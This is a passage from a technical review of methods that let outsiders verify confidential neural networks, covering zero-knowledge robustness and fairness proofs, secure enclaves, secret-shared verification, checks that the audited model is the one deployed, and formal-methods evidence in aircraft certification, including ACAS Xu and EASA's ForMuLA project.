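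PANDA's proof therefore establishes that a rounded calculation satisfies the required conditions. Zhong and colleagues say they have not shown that this makes the rounded network robust, let alone the original one. In their tests, rounding moved the final bounds by about 0.01% for the largest ReLU network and 6.3% for the largest tanh network, both with 14-bit numbers, and by 12.6% for a tiny network with 8-bit numbers. PANDA also confirmed every claim that CROWN had confirmed.

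This agreement doesn't show that PANDA rejects false claims, because CROWN had already certified every claim in the test. A stronger test would use networks with known counterexamples just inside the radius, like those in SoundnessBench, and check whether rounding ever makes PANDA accept a false claim. Until someone runs such a test or proves a limit on the rounding error, an outsider should ask for a margin well above the shifts measured here.

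Azkaban, another system from 2026, addresses the problem. According to Zhong and colleagues, it proves in zero knowledge that the company correctly ran DeepZono, the method behind the solver DeepZ. DeepZono encloses the possible values of each layer in a zonotope, a geometric shape that captures how the values depend on each other. Azkaban adds an interval analysis of the rounded numbers, so that rounding provably cannot turn a false claim into an accepted one. This analysis carries a lower and an upper limit through the calculation instead of a single rounded value. For the product above, the interval from 0.56 to 0.57 would be enough, because it contains 0.5625.

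Zhong and colleagues report that PANDA proves faster and produces much smaller proofs, but they suggest adapting Azkaban's analysis to give PANDA the same guarantee. For a regulator, that guarantee seems worth some extra time, since a proof that might be false because of rounding is open to the same doubts as a bare UNSAT result. With either system, the deployed network may still add its numbers in an order the proof doesn't account for.

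PANDA's secrecy is incomplete too. The public statement includes the number of layers, their sizes and the activation function. A company could hide the exact sizes by adding dummy layers and weights, but this would make the proof larger. More seriously, the program that Zhong and colleagues timed is not zero-knowledge. For simplicity, they used versions of the cryptographic protocols that leave out the masking, and they warn against using the program to protect a confidential model. They estimate that the full versions would multiply the proving time by only a small constant factor. The measurements show that the checks are practical at this scale, but nobody has yet timed PANDA with the weights hidden.

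### Proofs of fairness

An earlier system, *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), gives a proof to each person about whom a network makes a decision. A customer sends personal data to a company, such as a bank, and receives a decision with a certificate that contains a radius. The decision stays the same for any data within that distance of the customer's, whatever the values of listed sensitive attributes such as race or sex. The distance counts only the other attributes, such as income.

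Yadav and colleagues reduce this to robustness. They fix the sensitive attributes at one combination of values, find how far the other attributes can move before the decision changes, and repeat this for every combination. If the distance is 0.8 with one value for sex and 0.5 with the other, the certified distance is 0.5, the smaller of the two.

FairProof finds these distances using the fact that a ReLU network divides the space of inputs into regions with flat sides, and is linear within each region. An algorithm called GeoCert starts in the customer's region and crosses the nearest side first, then the next nearest, until it reaches one where the decision changes. Calculating the exact distance to a side takes a lot of computation in zero knowledge, so FairProof uses the distance to the infinite plane that contains the side, which is never larger. In two dimensions, suppose the customer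 is at (0, 0) and the side runs from (3, 4) to (3, 6). The exact distance is 5, but the distance to the line x = 3 is 3. The certificate can therefore understate the network's fairness but not overstate it.

On a standard data set of German credit applicants, a certificate took 1.17 minutes on average and occupied 43.5 kilobytes, but the networks were tiny because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Zhong and colleagues compared the systems on a FairProof network with hidden layers of 8 and 2 neurons. FairProof took 66 seconds to generate a proof and PANDA took 35, but FairProof's proof was faster to check (0.02 seconds against 1.2) and much smaller (19 kilobytes against 4 megabytes). On their smallest digit network, FairProof took more than an hour on four of five inputs and ran out of memory on the fifth. Zhong and colleagues had to rewrite part of FairProof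 for this comparison because its developers had not released the code, but the exponential growth makes the overall result plausible.

*FAIRZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proves a different kind of fairness for much larger networks. Its measure is statistical parity, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. If a lender approves 60% of one group and 52% of the other, the difference is 8 percentage points. One way to prove this figure is to prove every decision on a public data set separately. The result would apply only to that data set, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that an earlier system of this type would need 343,000 seconds, about four days, for a network with 62,000 parameters.

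FairZK instead uses the weights and a few statistics about the population to calculate an upper bound on the difference. For each attribute, the statistics are the gap between the two groups' averages and the largest distance between any value and its group's average. FairZK combines these with each layer's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer's weights can stretch a vector. The spectral norms limit how much a difference between the groups can grow as it passes through the network. The company then proves in zero knowledge that it calculated the bound correctly from the committed weights.

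Since this method involves no individual decisions, FairZK could produce a proof for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. That is 16 times the size of PANDA's largest network, but the two results are not comparable, because FairZK's average over groups is a much weaker result than PANDA's guarantee for every input in a region. A network can approve both groups at the same rate and still reverse a decision when one applicant's income changes by a dollar. The proof also depends on the published statistics. Zhang and colleagues suggest census data, but if a lender's applicants differ from the census population, the bound does not apply to them.

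| System | What the company proves | Scope | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | A decision does not depend on sensitive attributes | Neighbourhood of one person's data | Search through flat-sided regions |
| FairZK | Two groups' rates of favourable decisions differ by at most a stated amount | Any population with the stated statistics | Norms of the weight matrices |
| PANDA | The label stays the same, in rounded arithmetic | Neighbourhood of one input | CROWN |
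| Azkaban | Output bounds hold, with rounding accounted for | A stated set of inputs | DeepZono |

None of these systems has produced a safety proof for a language model. Zhang and colleagues mention a system, zkLLM, that can prove a single run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in 15 minutes on graphics processors, but the proof shows only what the committed model computed for one input.

### Hiding a solver's refutation

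PANDA fails on queries where CROWN's bounds are too loose, but a complete solver could settle some of them. In principle, a company could commit to the solver's refutation (the steps that lead to a contradiction) and prove in zero knowledge that every step is valid.

ZKUNSAT, published in 2022, lets a company prove that a secret formula with true-or-false variables is contradictory. Suppose the formula contains the clauses "p or q", "p or not q" and "not p". The first two clauses imply p whether q is true or false, and p contradicts the third. The company commits to the clauses and to each clause derived from them. It then proves that every derivation follows the permitted rule and that the last one ends in a contradiction. zkSMT, from 2024, extends the approach to formulas with arithmetic, like those that general-purpose SMT solvers handle. It was designed to let software companies prove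 that a program is safe without revealing it.

Nobody appears to have applied either system to a neural network. Zhong and colleagues knew of only one earlier zero-knowledge system for local robustness, FairProof, which does not use a solver's refutation. Berrang and colleagues say zero-knowledge proofs are still rare in formal verification.

Their own work on secret software comes closest, because it relies on Farkas' lemma, the theorem behind Marabou's certificates. One of their test programs opens a connection between two computers and retries a limited number of times if it gets no answer. The property to prove is that the program never waits forever. The company publishes a formula that assigns a number to each state of the program. This number must fall as the program keeps waiting, and it can't fall below zero, so the waiting must end.

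For each of the program's secret rules, the company has to prove that no permitted step breaks this pattern. It finds multipliers that combine the rule's conditions into a contradiction, commits to them, and proves in zero knowledge that they work. The system merges these proofs, which can number in the thousands, into one. Within two hours, it could handle programs with about two million states, while a version that goes through the states one by one could handle about 4,000.

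Each leaf of a network certificate requires the same kind of calculation, with only multiplications, additions and a comparison, all of which PANDA can already prove about hidden numbers. The main obstacle is size. Even the reduced certificates for ACAS Xu contain tens of thousands of vectors, and the company would have to prove each one correct. Merging the proofs, as Berrang and colleagues do, might make this practical, but nobody has tried it on a network.

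The company would also need to hide more than the weights. Berrang and colleagues warn that the public parts of a proof alone can reveal the secret, and they leave preventing such leaks as an open problem. In their system the certificate is public. A published case split for a network would show which ReLUs can be active or inactive in a given region, and an outsider with enough case splits could begin to reconstruct the weights.

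## Confidential access, and checking that the verified model is the one in use

A company that will not publish its weights can still let an outsider work with them under controlled conditions. This usually takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof and can cover any property a solver can handle, but the outsider has to trust more people or more machinery.

### Why queries are not enough

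The least access a company can give an auditor is query access, which lets the auditor choose inputs and see only the outputs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) found that most known voluntary audits of leading proprietary models had used query access, which they argue is too weak. Queries can expose a failure, but without further assumptions no finite number of them can rule failures out. A solver can rule out failures of a precisely defined property, but it needs the model's weights.

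Access to the weights also speeds up the search for failures. The strongest attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each pixel. A program that has the weights can compute the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network. With queries alone, it can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time, which takes 785 queries for each 28-by-28-pixel image. Casper and colleagues add that an auditor limited to queries cannot distinguish a model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it, and that a developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the flaw.

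*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to queries. It treats them as the minimum for an informative audit and examines when an auditor needs more. Queries carry fewer risks for the company, and they test the system as it behaves in practice. An auditor who receives a file of weights does not know whether the system customers use runs on the same weights.

The main objection to wider access is that the weights could leak, which would expose a trade secret and might let others misuse the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes theft of weights as a growing threat. Casper and colleagues reply that other industries already manage this risk. Financial auditors see confidential accounts under non-disclosure clauses, and US law requires them to be independent of their clients. Casper and colleagues also point out that AI companies regularly recruit researchers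 from competitors, so employees may be a greater danger to trade secrets than auditors.

The reply seems strong enough for the networks that solvers can handle. The theft of a collision-avoidance network would hurt its maker, but it seems unlikely to endanger the public as the theft of a frontier language model might. The security objection is strongest for models about which solvers can so far prove very little.

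### Four ways to run the check

| Arrangement | Whom the outsider must trust | What the company reveals | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights handed over under a confidentiality agreement | The auditor | All the weights, to the auditor | No special overhead, since the solver runs as usual |
| Auditor's solver on the developer's premises | The auditor and the developer's machines | The results that leave the building | No figures for solvers |
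| Run inside a secure enclave | The chip's manufacturer and whoever houses the machine | A signed result and fingerprints of the files | Ordinary safety tests, at about twice the cost |
| Computation split between two parties | The company, to follow the protocol, and a supplier of random numbers | The network's architecture and one bound per run | 0.1 to 200 seconds per pair of labels |

Handing over the weights gives the auditor the most freedom. The auditor can run several solvers, check certificates and generate the equations independently. Everyone else has to rely on the auditor's honesty, competence and computer security.

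The second arrangement keeps the weights on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues describe a remote interface through which an auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy it. In one version, the auditor develops tests on a mock model, then submits them to run on the real one. This would suit solvers, because the auditor could debug a query on a mock model with the same layers. Auditors could instead work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly sends over 300 inspectors to nuclear facilities.

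Someone still has to decide what information may leave the developer's site. Casper and colleagues note that a small subset of the weights is probably harmless, while the products of weights and neuron activations might allow an outsider to reconstruct the model. A proof certificate should stay on site because it might also allow this. Since the developer controls the machines, it could also load a different network or alter the result.

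### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory. It can also issue an attestation, which is a statement of which software it loaded, signed with a key designed to be impossible to extract. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's public key.

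Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to test a model that the auditor never sees:

1. The enclave starts from a published software image, creates an encryption key and attests to both.
2. The company checks the attestation and sends the weights in encrypted form. The auditor does the same with the test program and test data.
3. The enclave runs the tests and signs the score together with hashes (digital fingerprints) of the weights, program and data.
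4. The signed result goes into a public log.

Neither side sees the other's files. The prototype ran standard tests, such as one for toxic replies, on a language model with 8 billion parameters. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of CPU cores without an enclave, and $0.12 on a graphics processor. Using CPU cores instead of a graphics processor thus raised the cost about 22-fold, while adding the enclave roughly doubled it. The prototype also had to store each weight in only 4 bits to save memory.

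Schnabl and colleagues noted that an enclave could not yet span several graphics processors. Hardware has improved since then. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that also encrypts the links between graphics processors. In this system, the processors release their session keys only after attestation succeeds.

An earlier system, *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024), signs statements about a model's training, accuracy and robustness. "Robustness" here means accuracy on a set of adversarial examples, so the signature makes the test score trustworthy but does not prove that the model is robust. Neither team ran a solver in its enclave. If an enclave slowed a solver by a similar factor of two, a CROWN run that takes half a second would take one second, compared with the 226 seconds that PANDA needs for a zero-knowledge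 proof.

An attestation identifies the program that ran, but a signed UNSAT result is only as reliable as the solver. Running a certificate checker in the enclave would be safer. The signature would then cover only the check, and the certificate would never have to leave the enclave.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that enclaves are not designed to withstand an attacker with physical access, so the outsider must trust whoever houses the machine. Schnabl and colleagues are more optimistic about memory encryption, though they cite several successful attacks on enclaves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that attackers can learn secrets from a chip's power use and timing, and concludes that enclaves on AI chips need more research before regulators can rely on them. These warnings matter most when the company under audit houses the machine. Running the audit on several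 manufacturers' hardware would let each outsider choose whom to trust, but a flaw in any one of the systems could then expose the weights.

### Splitting the computation between two parties

In PANDA, the outsider knows the input and the company keeps the weights secret. A hospital checking whether a network is robust around one patient's scan may need to keep the scan secret too. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents SecureCROWN, which lets the two parties run CROWN together without showing each other their data.

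Each party splits each of its secret numbers into two random-looking shares that add up to it. Suppose the company has the weight 5 and the hospital has the input 3. The company splits 5 into 12 and −7, keeps 12, and sends −7 to the hospital. The hospital splits 3 into 20 and −17, keeps −17, and sends 20 to the company. To add the secrets, each party adds the two shares it holds. The company gets 32 and the hospital gets −24, which are shares of the sum, 8.

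Multiplication needs help from a dealer, who supplies shares of two random numbers and their product, say 2, 9 and 18. The parties jointly reveal 5 − 2 = 3 and 3 − 9 = −6. These differences disclose nothing, because neither party knows the 2 or the 9. Then

```
5 * 3  =  18 + (-6)*2 + 3*9 + 3*(-6)  =  15
```

Every secret on the right is multiplied only by a revealed number, so each party can compute its share of the answer alone.

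CROWN also has to choose a line for each ReLU, depending on whether the ReLU is active, inactive or undecided, and neither party may learn which. Song and colleagues replace the choice with one formula for all three cases. If the ReLU's input lies between l and u, the slope is

```
ReLU(u) / (ReLU(u) + ReLU(-l) + 0.0001)
```

This gives 0 for an inactive ReLU and almost 1 for an active one. For an input between −1 and 3, it gives 0.74998 instead of the exact slope, 0.75. The small constant prevents division by zero but makes the upper line slightly too low to be a valid bound. At 3, the line reaches 2.99993, while the ReLU is 3. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this could change a result when the final bound is very close to zero, and they leave a provably sound version to future work. In their tests on eight networks, SecureCROWN always gave the same result as ordinary CROWN. As with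 PANDA, an outsider should ask for a margin.

The largest network had ten layers of 200 neurons and classified small colour photographs. One run took 151 to 200 seconds, depending on the connection, and sent 604 megabytes between the parties. The dealer first had to prepare 31 gigabytes of random material. Each run compares only two labels, so a full robustness result for one photograph with ten possible labels would take nine runs, or 23 to 30 minutes, and about 280 gigabytes of random material.

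The guarantee of secrecy assumes that both parties follow the protocol and that the dealer does not collude with either. To estimate how much time and traffic protection against cheating would add, Song and colleagues used a general-purpose toolkit on a smaller network. Protection raised the time from 183 to 586 seconds and the traffic from 1.26 to 10.88 terabytes. SecureCROWN, without such protection, took 4.3 seconds. A specialised version with protection should need much less time and traffic than the toolkit, but nobody has built one. Even full protection would not stop the company from entering a different network at the start. Since only the hospital learns the bound, a regulator would have to take the hospital's word for it or repeat the run.

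### Which network is in use

All four arrangements give a result for one set of weights, but the product may use a different set. Someone may have loaded the wrong file, the company may have released an update, or it may have submitted a safer network for the audit than the one it sells. Reuel and colleagues list verifiable audits, including confirmation that the weights in use are the audited ones, among the open problems in AI governance.

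For equipment that contains the network, the simplest way to check the model is to compare hashes. The auditor publishes the hash of the file for which the property was proved, and an inspector computes the hash of the file in the device. If even one bit differs, the hashes will not match. The inspector has to read the file directly, since a device could be programmed to report the expected hash. The hash should also cover the software that scales the inputs and runs the network, because changes to that software, like changes to the weights, can invalidate the result.

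Signed releases spare owners from comparing files themselves. The manufacturer builds the device to load only files with a valid digital signature, and the auditor signs only files that have passed. Owners still have to trust the program that checks signatures. A signature also remains valid when someone later finds a counterexample, so the device needs a way to refuse withdrawn versions. A signature alone identifies only who approved the file. A useful signed statement would also include the property, the input set and the solver.

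Customers of an online service cannot inspect the network's file. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard cryptographic solution. The company publishes a commitment to its network before the audit, and the auditor certifies that commitment. Each answer to a customer then comes with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed network produced it. This is far too slow for a language model, since zkLLM takes 15 minutes to prove a single run. Customers could instead demand proofs for a random sample of answers. They would have to ask after receiving the answer, because otherwise the company could use the certified network only when it expected a check.

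Enclaves can show which model produced each answer, with less overhead. In the system designed by Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave that serves customers computes the hash of the weights it receives and stops if the hash differs from the one in the audit log. It signs each reply together with the prompt, the model's hash and the audit result. They suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use these records in court to show that the car was running the audited model. Microsoft already offers a related service. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's policy for confidential AI on Azure lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt, and anyone can verify the policy.

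### What happens after an update

Companies often quantise a network before release, storing its weights with fewer digits so that it runs faster. This can invalidate a proof about the original network. The water-tank controller described earlier adds 0.5 × ReLU(6 − h) metres per minute and provably keeps the level between 4 and 6 metres. Suppose the device stores weights in steps of 0.07, so that 0.5 becomes 0.49. At a level of 4 metres, the controller now adds 0.98 metres in a minute. If users draw off 1 metre in that minute, the level falls to 3.98 metres, outside the safe range. The weight changed by 2%, and ordinary tests could easily miss the difference.

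Schnabl and colleagues use an enclave to attest that a quantised network was derived from a particular original. They suggest that an audit of the quantised network can then replace an audit of the original. This may be reasonable for average test scores, but a proof about either network does not carry over to the other.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, can change every weight. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. After any such change, it is safest to run the solver again on the exact file the company will release.

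Parts of an old proof may still be useful after a network is updated. The certificate for the toy network of two ReLUs had three leaves, and only the third used the equation −2·f1 − b2 = 0. Suppose an update changes the −2 to −1.98. With the old multipliers, the combined equation now has 0.02·f1 left over. Since f1 is at most 4, the left side can be as high as −1.92 instead of −2, which is still negative. The old multipliers therefore prove the property for the new network, and the recipient only has to rerun the checker with the new equations. In a large certificate some leaves would probably fail, but the solver could redo only those parts of the search. The time saved depends on how far below zero the left side was in each leaf.

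*Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) presents zero-knowledge proofs that an updated network differs from a committed earlier version only in a permitted way. The limit may be on the total size of the change, the number of weights that differ, or the rank of the change, a measure of how simple its pattern is. To show that the size is within the limit, the company adds up all the changes with random plus and minus signs and proves that the total is small. It repeats this with fresh signs, because a large change might cancel out once but is unlikely to do so every time. The size of the proof does not grow with the number of weights, and the prototype worked on GPT-2.

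Shang and colleagues state that their proofs do not guarantee how the updated network behaves. But a limit on the size of a change could be combined with a proved margin to show that a property still holds. Suppose only the last layer changes, and the values entering it form a vector of length at most 10 for every input in the set. If the change to the weights that produce a score has length at most 0.01, the score can move by at most 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, and a property proved with a margin of 0.3 still holds. When earlier layers change too, later layers can magnify the effect, so this estimate soon becomes too loose to be useful.

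### Who chooses the inputs

To illustrate the warning from Zhong and colleagues about selective certificates, suppose a classifier is provably robust to small changes in 60% of the images it will process. The company can try about 167 images, keep the 100 that succeed and truthfully report 100 proofs. An auditor who drew 100 images at random would expect about 60 proofs.

Random selection also lets the auditor draw a conclusion about untested images. If all 100 randomly drawn images pass, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the network is provably robust around at least 97% of the images in the population they were drawn from. This calculation requires that the network does not depend on the draw. A developer who knows the images in advance can train the network until the solver succeeds on them, even if it would fail on others. Luck and colleagues found that cryptographic certification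 on a known data set does not necessarily carry over to new data.

The company should therefore commit to its network before the auditor draws the inputs, which should come from a source that resembles real use. For a medical network, this could be recent records from a hospital that did not supply training data. The report should count every "unknown" and timeout as a failure to prove robustness, because excluding them would leave only the inputs the solver could decide, which would bias the sample even though the company didn't choose it.

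After an update, the auditor needs new inputs if the company has seen the old ones. PANDA's inputs are public, so each audit needs new ones. An enclave or SecureCROWN can hide the inputs from the company, and the auditor could then reuse them to compare two versions of a network. Properties that cover a whole region avoid this problem. For example, Property 3 of the collision-avoidance networks applies to every encounter within its five intervals, so nobody chooses individual inputs to test.

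## Formal verification evidence in aircraft certification

Since 2011, aviation has had a published standard for using mathematical proofs as evidence about ordinary software, which gives a practical example of what an authority requires before it relies on a proof. The public record for neural networks is much more limited. It consists of research projects and draft guidance, and its solver results are for small and medium networks.

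### What a manufacturer submits

A company that wants approval for an aircraft or a piece of equipment applies to an authority, such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) or the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Early in the process, the company and the authority agree on how the company will show that it meets each requirement. Each agreed method is called a means of compliance.

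The usual means of compliance for software is the standard DO-178C. It sorts software by the worst effect a failure could have, from Level A (catastrophic) to Level D (minor), with a further level for software that cannot affect safety. Level A software must meet 71 objectives and Level D software 26. One objective is that tests cover every high-level requirement.

The company applying for certification keeps most of the evidence. It has to submit at least a plan, an index that identifies the exact version of the software, and a final summary. The authority's specialists can ask to inspect the rest, including code, test results and proofs, and they usually look at samples. They are like auditors working on the developer's premises, except that they can refuse approval.

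When existing rules do not settle a question, EASA can set out its expectations for one project in a Certification Review Item, and the FAA uses issue papers for the same purpose. An authority can therefore accept a new kind of evidence, such as a solver's result, before any general rule mentions it.

### What a proof can replace

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, sets the conditions for using proofs. Joyce (2011) explained in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* that the supplement applies only when formal analysis replaces some testing, and that the result should be at least as good as the conventional approach. An applicant may use proofs for a few objectives or as the main evidence for many.

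The supplement requires a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, a justification that the method is sound, and a list of all assumptions with reasons for accepting them. An UNSAT result alone would meet none of these requirements.

Suppose a function must keep a flap command between 0 and 40 degrees. A tester might try −5, 0, 20, 40 and 45. A proof covers every possible input, so it can replace these unit tests. In SPARK, a programming language designed for such proofs, developers write the requirement into the code as a contract, and an analysis tool proves that the code satisfies it.

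Engineers also use unit tests to find code that serves no requirement, by recording which parts of the code the tests run. Proofs do not provide this information, so DO-333 adds four objectives for applicants who replace the tests with proofs. They must show that the proofs fully cover each requirement, that the set of requirements is complete, that data do not flow between variables in unintended ways, and that the program contains no leftover code. According to Military Embedded Systems, a trade magazine, Airbus and Dassault Aviation have shown that a combination of proofs and reviews can meet these objectives.

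A proof about source code must also hold for the compiled program that runs on the aircraft. One method is to run the integration tests with the contracts switched on, so that the program checks them as it runs. If the compiler had introduced an error, a contract would very probably fail. The engineers then repeat the tests with the contracts switched off and confirm that the outputs are identical. *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020), a topic paper from FAS, a forum on aeronautical software, deals entirely with claiming credit for proofs at this stage.

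Applicants can also consult three worked examples that Boeing and Rockwell Collins wrote for *DO-333 case studies*, which NASA published for both applicants and authorities.

These rules are hard to apply to a neural network. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) explains that manufacturers want machine learning for problems that conventional engineering cannot readily solve, or that a network can solve more efficiently. But *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a talk on work at the equipment maker Collins Aerospace, pointed out that two of the usual checks are not meaningful for networks. The code of a network is mostly a loop that multiplies and adds, so a few tests will run all of it without revealing unintended behaviour. Engineers also cannot trace an individual weight to a requirement, as they can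 with a line of ordinary code. A solver can prove that a network meets a stated requirement, but not that the requirements are complete.

### Qualifying a solver or a checker

A solver is software, so a certification authority will want evidence that its output can be trusted. DO-178C assigns each tool a qualification level, from TQL-1 (most demanding) to TQL-5 (least demanding), according to the harm an error in the tool could do. A companion standard, DO-330, sets out the work required at each level.

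| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Checks the software, and its results also justify omitting other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Only checks the software | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A solver cannot insert an error into a network, but it can fail to detect one, so it would belong in the second or third row. At TQL-5, the applicant specifies what the tool must do in the project and tests that it does so in the environment where the engineers use it, which does not require the tool's source code. TQL-4 also requires some evidence about how the tool's developer specified and built it. Vendors of established tools prepare for requests for such evidence. AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards*, for example, covers tools for ordinary code that come with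 a manual describing the qualification data.

The tests for a neural network solver could include networks with planted counterexamples, like those in SoundnessBench. Keeping the solver qualified would be harder, because research solvers change every year and each new version would need at least a partial requalification.

Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification only if nobody verifies its output. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, similarly suggests that AI-based tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. This favours proof certificates, because if a checker confirms every UNSAT result, the applicant could qualify the checker and leave the solver unqualified. The applicant would still have to verify the preprocessing separately.

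### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known attempt to verify an aviation neural network began with a memory problem in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu is a version of ACAS X, which the FAA has been developing to succeed TCAS, the system that large commercial aircraft must carry to warn pilots of possible collisions. The designers of ACAS X treat an encounter as a decision problem under uncertainty and have a computer work out the best advice in advance. ACAS Xu advises horizontal turns and stores its advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes. Katz and colleagues reported concern that this was too much for certified avionics hardware.

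Researchers therefore trained neural networks to approximate the table. The advice depends on seven quantities. Five describe the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft. The other two are the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, for which the designers chose nine values. The researchers trained one network for each combination of these last two quantities, 45 in total. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters (*Automated Repair of Neural Networks*, 2022). Together the networks have about 600,000 parameters, which take up roughly 2.4 megabytes at 4 bytes each.

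Katz and colleagues listed ten desired properties in an appendix to their 2017 paper, although some later accounts mention nine. Property 3, which concerns an aircraft approaching head-on, looks like this in numbers:

```
distance to the other aircraft:   1,500 to 1,800 feet
its direction:                    within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead
its heading relative to ours:     at least 3.10 radians (177.6 degrees)
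our speed:                        at least 980 feet per second
its speed:                        at least 960 feet per second

required:   "clear of conflict" does not get the lowest score
```

The network scores each advisory, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. At these speeds the aircraft would reach each other within about a second.

Katz and colleagues proved Property 3 for 42 of the 45 networks. They left out the three that cover cases where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and at least a minute remains before the aircraft lose vertical separation. "Clear of conflict" may well be the right advice in those cases, since the aircraft will pass at different heights.

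*Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) searched the linear regions of each network one at a time, much as FairProof does, and found networks that violated Properties 3 and 4 after examining only one region in each. These may be the same three networks that Katz and colleagues had excluded. If so, the counterexamples are real but show only that someone applied the properties to networks they were not intended for. A disclosure therefore needs to state which networks and which inputs a property applies to.

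Violations of property 2 are harder to dismiss. The property requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score of the five advisories when an intruder is more than ten miles away and much slower. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples in most of the networks they tested. Such a network could advise an unnecessary turn, which seems less dangerous than missing an approaching aircraft but is still a defect that ordinary tests had not removed.

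Later researchers looked for safe regions instead of testing fixed properties. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) describes an analysis that found some regions safe for every advisory and others safe only for particular ones. It also found inputs where a small change led to a different advisory, and domain specialists confirmed these examples. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that verifying these networks with Reluplex took many hours and could exceed a 12-hour limit. Newer solvers are faster, and some can produce the certificates described earlier for these networks.

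No public record shows that the 45 networks were part of a certified product. The 2018 and 2019 papers both state that the FAA was exploring an implementation that used the networks. Since then, the networks have served mainly as a test case for solvers. EASA also chose ACAS Xu as one of three use cases for MLEAP, its research project on approving machine learning. The other two were speech recognition for air traffic control and visual maintenance inspection.

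Engineers at Collins and Boeing later applied Marabou to a different collision-avoidance network, developed at Boeing. Cofer reported that the engineers confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but found that it does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

The demonstration system did not depend on the network being right, because a conventional backup planner generated its own route and a monitor predicted where each route would lead and chose between them. The engineers also tested the system with a deliberately defective network. This design helps with certification because the monitor and the backup planner are ordinary software, to which DO-333 already applies. An applicant could base much of its safety case on these two components and use solver results about the network as supporting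 evidence.

### ForMuLA

EASA and Collins Aerospace studied this kind of evidence in a joint research project called ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance) and published the report in April 2023. The project did not certify a product. Its example was a convolutional network, a type often used for images and signals, that estimates how long a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so an error would not directly alter the aircraft's behaviour in flight.

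In a related paper, *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, the Collins researchers Kirov, Rollini, Di Guglielmo and colleagues (2023) explain how they turned requirements for this estimator into properties. Stability means that a small disturbance in the input should not change the estimate much. Monotonicity concerns how a sign of wear develops over time. For example, if the readings rise more steeply, the estimated life should not get longer.

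Collins also submitted three networks of this kind, of different sizes, to the solver competition. According to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), the robustness queries change 2 to 16 inputs by 5% to 40%, and the monotonicity queries shift the inputs by 5% to 20%. Ladner and colleagues report that the benchmark was still in use in 2026, so outsiders can rerun queries that came from an aviation company.

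The requirements apply to every input the network might receive, but proving them for all inputs was too difficult. Kirov and colleagues instead proved local versions around the points in their test data. To settle more queries, they combined computing guaranteed ranges for the output with running simulations to search for counterexamples. They left for future work the question of how well the local results represent the original requirements.

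EASA concluded in its summary of the project that formal methods can assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several of its certification objectives, and that the demonstrations provided "concrete evidence" of this. It added that the tools need to handle larger models and more kinds of application, and it recommended no particular tool. When it announced the report, EASA described some formal approaches as "efficient means of compliance" for objectives in its guidance. Cofer's slides list α,β-CROWN, NNV, Marabou and VeriNet as candidates for showing robustness.

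This favourable verdict comes from a report that EASA wrote with Collins, a company with an interest in the outcome. Cofer's slides list Collins's goals for the project, which included getting formal methods into EASA's guidance and establishing the company as a technical leader in the field. The verdict also concerns what formal methods could contribute, and EASA did not have to decide whether a particular set of proofs was sufficient for approval.

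### What EASA's guidance asks for

In March 2024, EASA published Issue 02 of its machine learning guidance, the Concept Paper. It lists objectives for applicants and, where possible, the means of compliance EASA expects to accept. A solver could help with three of the objectives.

| Objective | What the applicant must show | Position on formal methods |
|---|---|---|
| LM-12 | The trained network is stable throughout the conditions it is designed for | Not mentioned |
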